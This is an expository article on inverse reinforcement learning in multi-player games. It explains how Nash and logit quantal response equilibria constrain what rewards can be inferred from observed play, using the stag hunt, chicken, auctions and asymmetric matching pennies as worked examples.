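# Quantal Response Equilibrium in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Games: Uniqueness and Reward Inference

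## Inferring what players want from how they play

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour. An observer starts with a record of how the agent acted, assumes that it acted well or nearly well by its own standards, and looks for rewards that would make the behaviour sensible. Ng and Russell introduced the problem to machine learning in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, though economists had been working on close relatives of it since the 1970s. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a large practical use in which researchers fitted a model with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips to learn how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Recommendations based on the model improved route quality by 16 to 24%.

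Inferring rewards helps predict how people would behave if circumstances changed, though rewards aren't needed just to copy existing behaviour. For example, Denmark has long taxed new cars very heavily, with little variation over the years, so past sales are a poor guide to what buyers would do under a lower tax. An estimate of what buyers want from a car can be used to predict their choices under the lower tax, and Rawat and Rust cite a study that did this.

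The problem is harder with several agents, because the best action for each depends on what the others do. A driver who waits at a junction may be polite, or may expect the other car not to stop. To infer what the players want, an observer needs an assumption about how they respond to one another, which game theorists call an equilibrium concept. The best known is the Nash equilibrium, where every player responds optimally to all the others. In the looser quantal response equilibrium (QRE), players choose better actions more often, but every action has some chance of being chosen.

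### Games and Nash equilibrium

A game consists of players, each with a set of actions and a payoff function that assigns a number to every combination of the players' actions. Rock-paper-scissors has two players and three actions, with payoffs of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's actions, such as playing rock, paper and scissors with probability one third each. A pure strategy puts all the probability on one action.

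Rock-paper-scissors is a zero-sum game, since whatever one player wins the other loses. In a general-sum game, the payoffs need not add up to a constant, and the players' interests may partly align. For example, two drivers deciding which side of the road to drive on are both better off if they choose the same side.

In *Non-Cooperative Games*, Nash (1951) defined an equilibrium point as a combination of strategies in which each player's strategy maximises their own payoff given the others' strategies. He proved that every finite game has at least one if players may mix, meaning they may choose among actions at random. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is for both players to choose each action with equal probability. Nash also showed that a combination is an equilibrium exactly when every action a player uses with positive probability is a best action against the others' strategies,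 which makes equilibria easy to find in small games. A player who mixes two actions must therefore expect the same payoff from both.

A two-player zero-sum game may have several equilibria, but if each player picks a strategy from a different one, the result is still an equilibrium with the same expected payoffs. This need not hold in general-sum games, as a very small example can show.

### The stag hunt

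Two hunters each decide, without consulting the other, whether to hunt Stag or Hare. If both choose Stag, each gets 3. If both choose Hare, each gets 1. If they choose differently, both get 0.

| | Other plays Stag | Other plays Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Play Stag** | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **Play Hare** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Two numbers describe a player's incentives here. The stag gain, x = 3, is what a player gains by matching an opponent who plays Stag (3 rather than 0), and the hare gain, y = 1, is the same for an opponent who plays Hare.

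Suppose the opponent plays Stag with probability p. Then playing Stag has an expected payoff of xp = 3p, and playing Hare has an expected payoff of y(1 − p) = 1 − p. Stag is the better reply when p is above 1/4, and Hare is better when p is below it. Both players choosing Stag is therefore an equilibrium, and so is both choosing Hare. At p = 1/4, each action has an expected payoff of 3/4, so either action, or any mix of them, is a best reply. This gives a third equilibrium, in which both players choose Stag with probability 1/4. There are no others, because at any other p the best reply is a single action.

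In general, the mixed equilibrium has p = y/(x + y). If the stag gain x rose from 3 to 9 while y stayed at 1, the probability of Stag would *fall* from 1/4 to 1/10, because each player's probabilities in a mixed Nash equilibrium must keep the opponent indifferent. An observer who took frequent play as a sign of high payoff would therefore wrongly infer that the stag gain had fallen.

Each player's payoff is 3, 1 or 3/4 in the three equilibria. If one hunter plays Stag, as in the first equilibrium, and the other plays Hare, as in the second, both get nothing. Nash's definition treats all equilibria alike, so it doesn't determine which one the hunters will play. This problem is called equilibrium selection. Nash's own paper includes a two-player game with three equilibria, and he remarks there that empirical tests showed a tendency towards one of them.

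This game simplifies the standard stag hunt, which *The Stag Hunt* (Skyrms, 2001) traces to Rousseau. In the standard version, hunting hare is safe because a hunter gets 3 whatever the other does. Two hunters who both hunt stag get 4 each, but one who hunts stag alone gets 0. A hunter who thinks the other is equally likely to choose either should therefore hunt hare, which gives 3 against an average of 2 for stag. With the payoffs in the table, the same hunter should choose Stag, which averages 1.5 against 0.5 for hare. The simplified game therefore lacks the tension between safety and mutual benefit that interested Skyrms, but it still has several equilibria and can be described with two numbers.

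### Play over time

Most applications involve more than one round. In a Markov game, the players' joint action determines their current rewards and the probabilities of the next state. For example, if the two hunters take a stag today, the forest may be emptier tomorrow. *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Freihaut and Ramponi, 2025) defines each player's reward as a function of the state and everyone's actions, and each player's strategy, or policy, as the probability of each action in each state. A Markov game with one player is a Markov decision process, the usual setting for reinforcement learning.

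A value function gives the total reward a player can expect from each state onwards under given strategies. Each period of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a hunter who receives 3 in every period has a value of 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30.

### One agent, many rewards

Even with a single agent, the observer cannot determine the reward function from behaviour alone. A large set of reward functions makes the observed policy optimal, a problem Ng and Russell called degeneracy. The simplest example is a constant reward function, such as a reward of 5 for every action in every state, which makes every policy optimal.

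Ruling out added constants by convention still leaves less obvious alternatives. For example, an agent with discount factor γ = 0.9 moves between home and an office, choosing each period whether to stay or move. Suppose the reward for moving to the office falls by 9, the reward for staying there rises by 1 each period, and the reward for leaving rises by 10. This works like a refundable deposit with fair interest. The 10 returned one period after the move is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 at the time of moving, which offsets the initial loss. If the agent stays longer, the interest exactly makes up for the wait. The agent therefore makes the same decisions under two quite different reward functions. Changes of this kind are called reward shaping.

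Noise in the behaviour helps, perhaps surprisingly. Entropy measures the randomness of a strategy:

$$H(\pi) = -\sum_a \pi(a)\log \pi(a).$$

It is 0 for a pure strategy, about 0.69 for a fair coin, and about 0.56 for the stag hunt's mix of 1/4 and 3/4. Under entropy regularisation, the agent maximises its discounted rewards plus a temperature τ times the entropy of its own strategy in each state it visits. The best policy then gives every action a positive probability,

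$$\pi(a\mid s) = \exp\!\left(\frac{Q(s,a) - V(s)}{\tau}\right),$$

where Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, and V(s) is the value of the state. Econometricians reached the same formula by another road. They suppose that the agent maximises exactly but also responds to random payoff shocks that the observer cannot see. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, proves that, for shocks from a particular bell-shaped but lopsided distribution (the Gumbel), no record of states and actions could tell the two models apart.

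Suppose a noisy agent with τ = 1 faces a one-off choice between two actions and goes left 75% of the time. These frequencies imply that the reward for left exceeds the reward for right by τ log(0.75/0.25) = log 3, or about 1.1. The two rewards themselves stay unknown, because adding the same amount to both would not change the frequencies. If the agent were an exact maximiser, always going left would show only that the reward for left is at least as high as the reward for right.

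Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly how much stays unknown when there are many states. Pick any number v(s) for each state. Then exactly one reward function produces the observed policy and has v as its value function:

$$r(s,a) = \tau\log\pi(a\mid s) + v(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[v(s')\mid s,a\big],$$

where s′ is the next state. Counting unknowns gives the same answer. With n states and k actions there are nk rewards to find. The policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, since the probabilities in each state must add up to 1, and n numbers are left free. The office deposit is the case where v goes up by 10 at the office and by nothing at home.

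More data of the same kind will not remove this freedom, because the formula already assumes that the policy is known exactly. Some statistical work therefore picks one reward from the set by convention and studies how well a finite sample recovers it. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does this, using least squares to pick the reward.

Cao and colleagues proved, however, that the reward function can be determined up to an added constant by observing two agents that share it but have different discount factors or sufficiently different environments. In the office example, a second agent with γ = 0.5 would value the 10 returned next period at only 5 when it moves, so the deposit would be a net loss and the agent would go to the office less often. An observer who sees both agents can therefore tell whether there is a deposit.

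Cao and colleagues stated a condition for how different the environments must be, but it is hard to check in practice. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) replaced it with an equivalent condition on the rank of a matrix, which is the number of independent columns. The matrix is built from the two agents' discount factors and transition probabilities, with two columns for each state. With n states, the observer can recover the reward up to a constant if and only if the rank is 2n − 1, which is one less than full rank because the constant cannot be determined. The home and office example has two states and a rank of 3, so it meets the condition.

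Rolland and colleagues also showed that no number of agents is enough if part of the state evolves independently of the agent's actions. For example, a bonus of 5 on every rainy day doesn't change how an agent acts in any environment, because its actions don't affect the rain. Cao and colleagues warn that when the condition only just holds, small errors in the estimated policies can cause large errors in the inferred reward.

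The theorem also assumes that the temperature τ is known. Doubling both the rewards and τ leaves behaviour unchanged, so an observer who does not know τ cannot recover the scale of the rewards either. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026) points out that adding a constant to the rewards is harmless only in some settings. If the agent can end the task early, an extra 1 per period gives it a reason to continue.

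### From rewards to play and back

It is easy to confuse how many equilibria a given reward function has with how many reward functions could have produced a given equilibrium. The first question concerns the forward map from rewards to play, and the second is the inverse problem.

Even when each reward function leads to only one pattern of behaviour, different reward functions can lead to the same behaviour, just as 3 and −3 have the same square. Kang shows that an entropy-regularised agent has exactly one optimal policy for each reward function. The equation for the agent's values is a contraction, meaning that each application shrinks the distance between any two candidate solutions to at most γ times what it was, so only one candidate can satisfy it. But an observer of a single such agent can infer its reward function only up to one free number for every state.

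Games also make it harder to predict play from rewards. Freihaut and Ramponi stress that a game's equilibria can differ in value, whereas a single agent's optimal policies, without entropy, all have the same value. In the stag hunt, for example, the equilibria are worth 3, 1 and 3/4. Adding entropy to each player's objective turns the Nash equilibria into quantal response equilibria (QREs), and whether there is only one depends on the temperature. Even when the QRE is unique, the rewards remain ambiguous. Freihaut and Ramponi conclude that in general-sum Markov games, without further assumptions about the rewards, an observer can recover a player's reward for an action only as an average over what the opponents do.

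## What an observed Nash equilibrium reveals about rewards

Suppose an observer sees both hunters choose Stag every time. If the observer assumes that this is a Nash equilibrium, then neither hunter would gain by switching to Hare while the other keeps playing Stag. For the first hunter, this means

$$R_1(\text{Stag}, \text{Stag}) \ge R_1(\text{Hare}, \text{Stag}),$$

and a matching condition holds for the second. The observer learns that the stag gain x is at least 0, but not that it is 3. About the hare gain y the observer learns nothing, because neither hunter ever faces an opponent who plays Hare.

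Freihaut and Ramponi give two payoff tables that fit the same observation. In this one, x is 2 and y is −1:

| | Other plays Stag | Other plays Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Play Stag** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Play Hare** | 0, 0 | −1, −1 |

Stag is now a dominant strategy, meaning it is better whatever the other hunter does. An observer who settled on these payoffs would expect one hunter to hunt stag even if the other only hunts hare. In the true game, the first hunter would switch to Hare and get 1 instead of 0.

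Their other table has x = 0 and y = −9:

| | Other plays Stag | Other plays Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Play Stag** | 2, 2 | −1, 2 |
| **Play Hare** | 2, −1 | −10, −10 |

Here, it is also an equilibrium for one hunter to play Stag while the other plays Hare. The hunter playing Hare gets 2 and would still get 2 by switching to Stag, while the hunter playing Stag gets −1 and would get −10 by switching to Hare. In the true game, each hunter would do better by switching alone.

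These new equilibria depend on an exact tie between two payoffs of 2. If the observer required Stag to be strictly better than Hare against Stag, a mismatch could not be an equilibrium, because one hunter would be playing Hare against Stag. With a third action, however, the problem can arise even without ties. If the hunters could also hunt Boar, seeing them both play Stag would not constrain their payoffs when one plays Hare and the other Boar, so the observer could choose payoffs that make that outcome a strict equilibrium.

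The amount an observed equilibrium leaves undetermined about the rewards grows quickly with the size of the game. When two players have ten actions each, each player has 100 payoffs, and a pure equilibrium gives only nine inequalities about them.

### Mixed play

Mixed play is more informative, because the hunters must be indifferent between their two actions. When each plays Stag with probability 1/4, indifference requires x/4 = 3y/4, or x = 3y. The observer learns the ratio of the two gains but not their size, since x = 300 and y = 100 produce the same play as x = 3 and y = 1.

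The observed mix doesn't even determine the signs of x and y. With x = −3 and y = −1, Stag and Hare both have an expected payoff of −3/4, so the same mix is still an equilibrium. But this is an anti-coordination game, in which each hunter would rather do the opposite of the other, and its pure equilibria are the two outcomes where one hunter chooses Stag and the other chooses Hare.

Each hunter's probabilities keep the *other* hunter indifferent. If the two hunters had different gains, an observer would therefore have to infer the first hunter's ratio from how often the second plays Stag.

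### The feasible reward set

Freihaut and Ramponi define the feasible reward set as all the reward functions under which the observed policies form a Nash equilibrium. If π is the observed combination of policies, a reward function belongs to the set when

$$V_i^{(\pi_i,\,\pi_{-i})}(s) \ge V_i^{(\pi_i',\,\pi_{-i})}(s)$$

for every player i, every state s and every alternative policy π′ᵢ. Here π₋ᵢ stands for the policies of everyone except player i. It is the same on both sides, so the definition never asks how a player would do against opponents who behave differently.

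For a pure equilibrium, there is an explicit formula. Pick any number Vᵢ(s) for each state, and any penalty Aᵢ(s, a) of at least 0 for each action that player i could have taken but did not. As long as the opponents act as observed, the reward is

$$R_i(s,a) = V_i(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V_i(s')\mid s,a\big] - A_i(s,a),$$

where a is the joint action and the penalty is 0 for the player's observed action. This closely resembles the formula of Cao and colleagues for a single noisy agent, with −A in place of τ log π. But a player in a pure Nash equilibrium never takes the other actions, so the observer knows only that the penalty is not negative, whereas a noisy agent's frequencies reveal its size.

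When an opponent acts differently from what was observed, the reward can be anything. Freihaut and Ramponi's printed formula omits this exception and sets the penalty to 0 in such cases, which cannot be right. In the one-shot stag hunt, γ is 0 and V is 3, so the formula would give a hunter 3 for playing Stag against Hare. The true payoff is 0, so the true game would fall outside its own feasible set. Their stag hunt example correctly leaves these payoffs free.

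### The Nash gap

An observer may want to use a recovered reward function to train new policies, perhaps for a changed environment. To judge the result, it is not enough to compare values with those of the original players, because a game's equilibria can differ in value. Freihaut and Ramponi instead use the Nash gap, which is the most that any player could gain in the true game by changing only their own policy:

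$$\mathcal{E}(\hat\pi, R) = \max_i \Big[\max_{\pi_i} V_i(\pi_i, \hat\pi_{-i}) - V_i(\hat\pi)\Big].$$

The gap is 0 exactly when the new policies form a Nash equilibrium of the true game. If one hunter plays Stag and the other Hare, the first could gain 1 by switching and the second could gain 3, so the gap is 3.

Freihaut and Ramponi prove that policies trained on a feasible reward function can have a gap of order 1/(1 − γ). This is the largest possible order, because the total value of bounded rewards grows at the same rate. In their example, two players choose Left or Right once, and their choices determine what both receive in every later period.

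| First player, second player | True rewards now | True reward per later period | Recovered rewards now | Recovered reward per later period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, Left | 3, 2 | 1 | 2, 2 | 1 |
| Left, Right | 0, 0 | 0 | −1, 2 | 1 |
| Right, Left | 0, 0 | 0 | 2, −1 | 1 |
| Right, Right | 2, 3 | 1 | −2, −2 | −1 |

The observer sees both players choose Left, which is an equilibrium under both the true and the recovered rewards. But under the recovered rewards, the two mismatches are also equilibria. If the first player learns to play Left and the second Right, they get nothing in the true game, now or later. With γ = 0.9, the first player could switch to Right and receive 2 now and 1 in every later period, so the gap is 2 + 9 = 11. With γ = 0.99, it would be 101.

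If a learning algorithm is equally likely to reach each of the recovered game's three pure equilibria, it will end in a mismatch two thirds of the time. The expected gap is then at least 2/(3(1 − γ)), or about 6.7 when γ = 0.9.

Freihaut and Ramponi state the result for any algorithm that picks a non-constant feasible reward function, but their proof only presents one bad reward function that an algorithm could pick. It doesn't show that every algorithm would pick something similar. The mismatches again depend on exact ties. In the first mismatch, for example, the second player gets 2 now and 1 in each later period, which is exactly what Left would have given.

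They also repeated an experiment on this game 10,000 times. Each time, they computed a Nash equilibrium of the first-period choice and used an inverse reinforcement learning algorithm to find a reward function that fits it. They then counted the new pure equilibria, picked one of the recovered game's equilibria at random and measured its gap in the true game. Two of the four pure combinations are already equilibria, so at most two can be new. New equilibria appeared, and players could gain by deviating from them in the true game. When the players were in a quantal response equilibrium, no new pure equilibria appeared.

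How often the failure occurs depends heavily on how the algorithm chooses rewards and whether the observed equilibrium is pure or mixed. Freihaut and Ramponi allow any algorithm that returns rewards under which the observed strategies are an equilibrium. If the observed equilibrium is pure, a new pure equilibrium requires an exact tie, which almost never happens when the algorithm draws rewards at random from a continuous range. If it is mixed, the algorithm can also create new equilibria by reversing the signs, as in the stag hunt with x = −3 and y = −1.

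In another, more encouraging experiment, two agents moved around a three-by-three grid, each towards its own goal, in a pure Nash equilibrium. This time the algorithm looked for rewards that made the observed actions better than the alternatives by the widest possible margin, which discourages ties. In the original grid, copying the agents' actions sometimes worked better than training on the recovered rewards when data were scarce. But after the researchers added an obstacle, one of the agents trained by copying never reached its goal, while training on the recovered rewards gave a smaller Nash gap. In simple environments, then, one equilibrium can be enough to find a useful reward function, even though many bad ones also fit.

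### Requiring every equilibrium

As a remedy, Freihaut and Ramponi propose keeping only the reward functions under which *every* equilibrium of the true game is still an equilibrium. (They print a strict inequality, which no reward function could satisfy, because the equilibrium policy is itself one of the alternatives. The definition needs "at least as good".)

This works fairly well in the stag hunt. The equilibrium where both players choose Stag requires x ≥ 0, the one where both choose Hare requires y ≥ 0, and the mixed one requires x = 3y. Together, these conditions rule out both misleading tables and the game with reversed signs. They don't determine the size of the gains, and they allow x = y = 0, which makes every combination of strategies an equilibrium.

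But an observer rarely sees every equilibrium. Hunters who have settled on Stag will not show the other two equilibria, and the observer cannot calculate them without knowing the rewards. Freihaut and Ramponi also suggest designing an algorithm that picks rewards under which the observed equilibrium is the only one. In the stag hunt, this algorithm would exclude the true rewards, which produce three equilibria.

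Finding equilibria is hard even when the rewards are known. Computing a single Nash equilibrium of a general-sum game is PPAD-hard, which means that a fast method would also solve a large class of other problems whose solutions must exist but may be difficult to find. *Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Certain General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Lin, Adams and Beling, 2018) notes that determining how many equilibria there are is NP-hard.

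The inverse problem is easier in small one-shot games. If the observer knows the players' strategies, the equilibrium conditions are linear inequalities in the payoffs, and linear programming can find payoffs that satisfy them. But the payoff table soon becomes too big to write down as players are added. With 30 players who have two actions each, it has more than a billion entries per player.

Kuleshov and Schrijvers (2015), in *Inverse Game Theory*, therefore studied succinct games, which describe the payoffs with far fewer numbers. According to Freihaut and Ramponi's summary, the paper gives polynomial-time algorithms when the observer knows the game's structure and the players are in a coarse correlated equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, players can coordinate through a shared signal, and none would gain by committing to a fixed action before seeing it. If the structure is unknown, the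 problem is NP-hard. Freihaut and Ramponi conclude that one should not expect polynomial-time algorithms for inferring payoffs from Nash equilibria without further assumptions.

### Assuming more about the players

One way to deal with several equilibria is to assume that the players choose a particular kind. Lin and colleagues develop methods for five such assumptions in two-player games.

| Assumed play | What it requires |
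|---|---|
| Utilitarian cooperative strategy | The players maximise the sum of their payoffs |
| Adversarial equilibrium | A Nash equilibrium in which neither player is hurt if the other deviates |
| Coordination equilibrium | A Nash equilibrium that gives each player their highest payoff in the game |
| Utilitarian correlated equilibrium | The highest total payoff of any equilibrium in which players may coordinate through a signal |
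| Utilitarian Nash equilibrium | The highest total payoff of any Nash equilibrium |

The observer must know in advance which assumption is right, because Lin and colleagues say it cannot be inferred from the players' actions. Even the right assumption may not narrow down the rewards much. If both hunters playing Stag is a coordination equilibrium, no other outcome can give either of them more. Both misleading tables pass this test, because 2 is the highest payoff in each. They also pass the utilitarian tests, because no other outcome has a higher total payoff.

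For the first three assumptions in the table, Lin and colleagues choose among the remaining reward functions with a Gaussian prior, a bell-shaped distribution that represents the observer's initial beliefs about the rewards. The method returns the most probable rewards that satisfy the constraints, so the prior determines any aspect of the rewards that the constraints leave open.

Lin and colleagues also state that a utilitarian Nash equilibrium is always unique. The two drivers choosing a side of the road are a counterexample, because they do equally well if both keep left or both keep right.

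Fu, Tacchetti and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Strategic Structures in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid computing equilibria. Their method considers one player at a time, keeps the other players' strategies fixed as observed, and solves the resulting single-agent problem. It assumes that, under every reward function being considered, a player retrained with the single-agent algorithms earns within some small ε of what the original player earned.

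Given this, the observed play is within ε of an equilibrium under the recovered rewards. In one-shot games with N players, the retrained strategies are within 2Nε of an equilibrium under the true rewards, provided the original play was an exact equilibrium and the method's reward class is broad enough. This guarantee avoids the mismatches in Freihaut and Ramponi's example because each player retrains against the opponents' observed strategies, rather than searching with the other players for a new equilibrium. The guarantee does not extend to Markov games, where players affect one another's future states.

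The weakness is that the recovered rewards do not depend on what the opponents do. Fu and colleagues illustrate this with the game of chicken, in which two drivers approach a junction and each can swerve or go straight. If both go straight, they crash and each gets −10. The researchers inferred rewards from an equilibrium in which the first driver swerves and the second goes straight. The first driver's inferred reward was 0.255 for swerving and −0.245 for going straight, regardless of what the second does. The second driver's inferred rewards showed a similar preference for going straight.

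The recovered game has no conflict between the drivers, and Fu and colleagues describe it as cooperative. It explains the observed behaviour, but it predicts that the first driver would swerve even against a driver who swerves. In the true game, the first driver would go straight in that case and get 1 instead of 0.

Their auction experiment shows that this can lower a bidder's earnings. Four simulated bidders competed in a first-price auction, where the highest bidder wins and pays their bid. The researchers inferred one bidder's rewards, then lowered the average value that the other three placed on the item and let the bidders reach a new equilibrium. A bidder with the true rewards earned 0.464 on average. One that used rewards recovered with a flexible neural network earned 0.366, no better than the 0.386 from keeping the old bidding strategy.

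When the researchers built the auction's rules into the reward function and inferred only the bidder's valuation, the bidder earned 0.458. The rules supplied the payoffs that the original equilibrium did not determine. When the rules are unknown, Fu and colleagues suggest observing the same player against different opponents, which would reveal more of the payoff table.

### Mistakes

So far, the observer has known the players' strategies exactly. An observer who has only a record of individual actions faces another difficulty when assuming exact Nash play. If the hunters' equilibrium is for both to play Stag, the probability of Hare is 0, so a single Hare played by mistake gives the whole record a likelihood of 0, however many times the hunters played Stag.

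Suppose the hunters play 100 rounds and make 200 choices, of which 199 are Stag and one is Hare. The mixed equilibrium can explain this record, but only with strange payoffs. Its probability of Stag is y/(x + y), which equals 199/200 when y is 199 times x. The observer would conclude that hunters who almost always hunt stag have far more to gain from hare. (If the game has several equilibria, the observer must also decide how likely the hunters were to play each one.)

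The observer could instead allow approximate equilibria, in which no player can gain more than some small amount by switching. With the true payoffs, hunters who play Stag 99.5% of the time have a Nash gap of only about 0.015. But multiplying all the payoffs by a small number shrinks the gap by the same factor, so with small enough payoffs any behaviour would count as an approximate equilibrium. An approximate equilibrium also doesn't specify how likely each mistake is, so the observer cannot use how often players make a mistake to estimate how much payoff it loses them.

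## The logit quantal response equilibrium and how it differs from Nash equilibrium

McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, introduced the quantal response equilibrium by taking a statistical model of individual choice and applying it to games. Psychologists already used such models for experiments in which people judge which of two lights is brighter. People seldom get this wrong when one light is much brighter, as Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005), in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, explain, but they do little better than guess when the lights are nearly equal. In a game, expected payoff takes the place of brightness. ("Quantal" means that the choice is among separate options, such as Stag and Hare.)

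### Random payoff disturbances

Let uᵢ(a) be the payoff that player i can expect from action a, given the strategies the other players actually use. McKelvey and Palfrey add a random disturbance to the payoff of each action, and the player picks the action with the highest total:

$$u_i(a) + \varepsilon_i(a).$$

The other players cannot see these disturbances, so the choice looks random to them. The probability of an action is the chance that its total is highest. A QRE is a combination of strategies in which each player's strategy is the noisy response to the others' strategies. McKelvey and Palfrey proved that every finite game has at least one. The proof uses a standard fixed-point theorem, which applies because noisy responses vary continuously with the others' strategies.

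So far the disturbances could have almost any distribution, which is too permissive. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, proved that in any finite game, any strategies that give every action some probability form a QRE for some choice of disturbances that average zero. In an example from Goeree and colleagues, two actions are worth 1 and 2, and only the worse one has a disturbance. The disturbance is 2 with 90% probability and −18 with 10% probability, so it averages zero, yet the player picks the worse action 90% of the time.

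Researchers avoid this by assuming that a player's disturbances are independent and all have the same distribution. Better actions then have higher probabilities. Haile and colleagues found that their result still holds if either assumption is dropped, so an observer needs both.

### Two routes to the logit formula

Most applications use the Gumbel distribution, for which

$$\Pr(\varepsilon \le z) = \exp\!\left(-e^{-z/\tau}\right).$$

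The temperature τ sets the amount of noise. The standard deviation of a disturbance is about 1.28τ, in the same units as the payoffs.

To see what this implies for choices, imagine that each action has an alarm clock that rings at a random moment, and the player takes the action whose clock rings first. If ε has the Gumbel distribution, then e^(−ε/τ) behaves like the waiting time for a memoryless clock that rings once a minute on average. The action with the highest u + ε is also the one with the smallest e^(−(u+ε)/τ), and this is the waiting time for a clock that rings e^(u/τ) times a minute on average. When several such clocks run independently, the chance that a particular one rings first is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates. The probability of action a is therefore

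$$\pi_i(a) = \frac{\exp(u_i(a)/\tau)}{\sum_b \exp(u_i(b)/\tau)}.$$

This is the logit response, which *Smooth Nash Equilibria* (2023) traces to McFadden's 1973 work on individual choice. The ratio of two actions' probabilities depends only on the difference in their payoffs. At τ = 1, an action whose payoff is 1 lower than another's has about 37% of the other's probability, and one whose payoff is 5 lower has less than 1%.

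The other route is entropy regularisation, in which there are no disturbances and the player chooses a whole strategy to maximise

$$\sum_a \pi_i(a)\,u_i(a) + \tau H(\pi_i).$$

Increasing the probability of action a changes this objective at the rate uᵢ(a) − τ log πᵢ(a) − τ. At the best strategy, this rate must be the same for every action, or the player could gain by moving probability from one action to another. So uᵢ(a) − τ log πᵢ(a) is the same for all actions, and since the probabilities must add up to 1, the logit formula follows. Every action gets positive probability because −τ log πᵢ(a) grows without limit as the probability shrinks, so at a small enough probability the entropy gained from playing an action outweighs the lost payoff.

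A logit QRE is a Nash equilibrium of a modified game in which each player's payoff includes τ times the entropy of their own strategy. *Inverse Matrix Games with Unique Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Yu, Salfity and colleagues, 2022) proves this equivalence for games with any number of players.

The two routes also agree about how well the player does. In both, the value of the choice is

$$\tau \log \sum_a \exp(u_i(a)/\tau),$$

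provided the Gumbel disturbances are shifted to average zero. With two actions worth 1 each and τ = 1, this comes to 1 + log 2, or about 1.69. On the entropy route, the extra 0.69 is the bonus for tossing a fair coin. On the other, it is the average benefit of taking whichever action has the better disturbance.

### What the noise stands for

Whether the player receives that 0.69 depends on what the noise is. If the disturbances are errors in judging payoffs, the player gets only 1 and misperceives the extra 0.69. *Endogenous Barriers to Learning* (2023) quotes McKelvey and Palfrey as expecting players' estimates to become more precise with experience. On this reading, τ should fall with practice.

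The disturbances may instead be real preferences the observer has left out. For example, a hunter whose knee is sore today would rather not chase a stag. Such a player maximises exactly and does receive the 1.69. *A Statistical Theory of Equilibrium in Games* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1996) shows that QREs correspond to equilibria of games in which players have private information about their own payoffs. Practice wouldn't remove these differences in preferences, so there is no reason to expect τ to fall.

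A third possibility, based on the entropy formula, is that precision takes effort. Maximising payoff plus τH is the same as maximising payoff minus an effort penalty of τ(log m − H), where m is the number of actions. This penalty is zero for choosing uniformly at random and τ log m for always choosing the same action. The player therefore tolerates mistakes when avoiding them would take more effort than the extra payoff is worth.

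In reinforcement learning, programmers often add the noise deliberately so that an algorithm keeps trying actions that currently look poor. They do this with an entropy term and choose τ themselves.

The observed frequencies are not enough to tell these cases apart, but the difference affects how an observer should use the inferred rewards. An assistant should correct a hunter who plays Hare by mistake, but respect the choice of one who plays it because of a sore knee. Predictions about more experienced players also depend on whether τ would stay the same.

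### Asymmetric matching pennies

With two players, Row and Column, the logit responses give a pair of equations:

$$\pi_R(a) \propto \exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\tau}\sum_b \pi_C(b)\,u_R(a,b)\Big), \qquad \pi_C(b) \propto \exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\tau}\sum_a \pi_R(a)\,u_C(a,b)\Big).$$

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so each player's probabilities have to be scaled to add up to 1. Each player's strategy appears in the other's equation, and an equilibrium has to satisfy both equations at once.

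In the following game, each player shows one side of a coin, heads (H) or tails (T). Row wants the coins to match, especially on heads, and Column wants them to differ.

| | Column plays H | Column plays T |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays H** | 9, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Row plays T** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

Row plays H with probability p, and Column plays H with probability q. Row's expected payoff is 9q from H and 1 − q from T. Column's is 1 − p from H and p from T. In the only Nash equilibrium, each player makes the other indifferent between H and T, so q = 0.1 and p = 0.5, which means Row plays H only half the time despite the possible payoff of 9.

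At τ = 1, the logit equations are

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(10q-1)}}, \qquad q = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(1-2p)}}.$$

One way to solve them is to start with a guess and substitute back and forth. If Column plays H half the time, Row's response is p = 0.982. Column's response to that is q = 0.276, which brings Row down to 0.853, which brings Column up to 0.330. The numbers settle at p = 0.894 and q = 0.313. (At τ = 0.1, the same procedure swings ever more widely and never settles. Turocy (2016), in *Doing statistical game theory*, warns against it, and recommends following the equilibrium step by step as the temperature changes.)

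Row now plays heads far more than half the time, and the size of the prize affects how often:

| Row's payoff for (H, H) | Row plays H, Nash | Column plays H, Nash | Row plays H, logit | Column plays H, logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.722 | 0.391 |
| 9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.894 | 0.313 |

Row's payoff affects only Column's play in the Nash equilibrium, but in the logit equilibrium it also affects Row's own play. Goeree and colleagues prove that this own-payoff effect does not depend on the logit formula. It holds in games of this kind whenever responses are smooth, every action has positive probability, an action becomes more likely as its payoff rises, and better actions are more likely than worse ones.

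Suppose the prize rises but Row does not play heads more often. Then Column has no reason to play heads less often, so heads becomes more attractive to Row. Row must therefore play heads more often, which contradicts the assumption.

McKelvey and Palfrey fitted the logit model to an experiment with a prize of 4. For the first 16 rounds, Turocy's replication gives fitted probabilities of 0.62 and 0.38. The observed frequencies were 0.53 and 0.37, and the Nash probabilities are 0.5 and 0.2.

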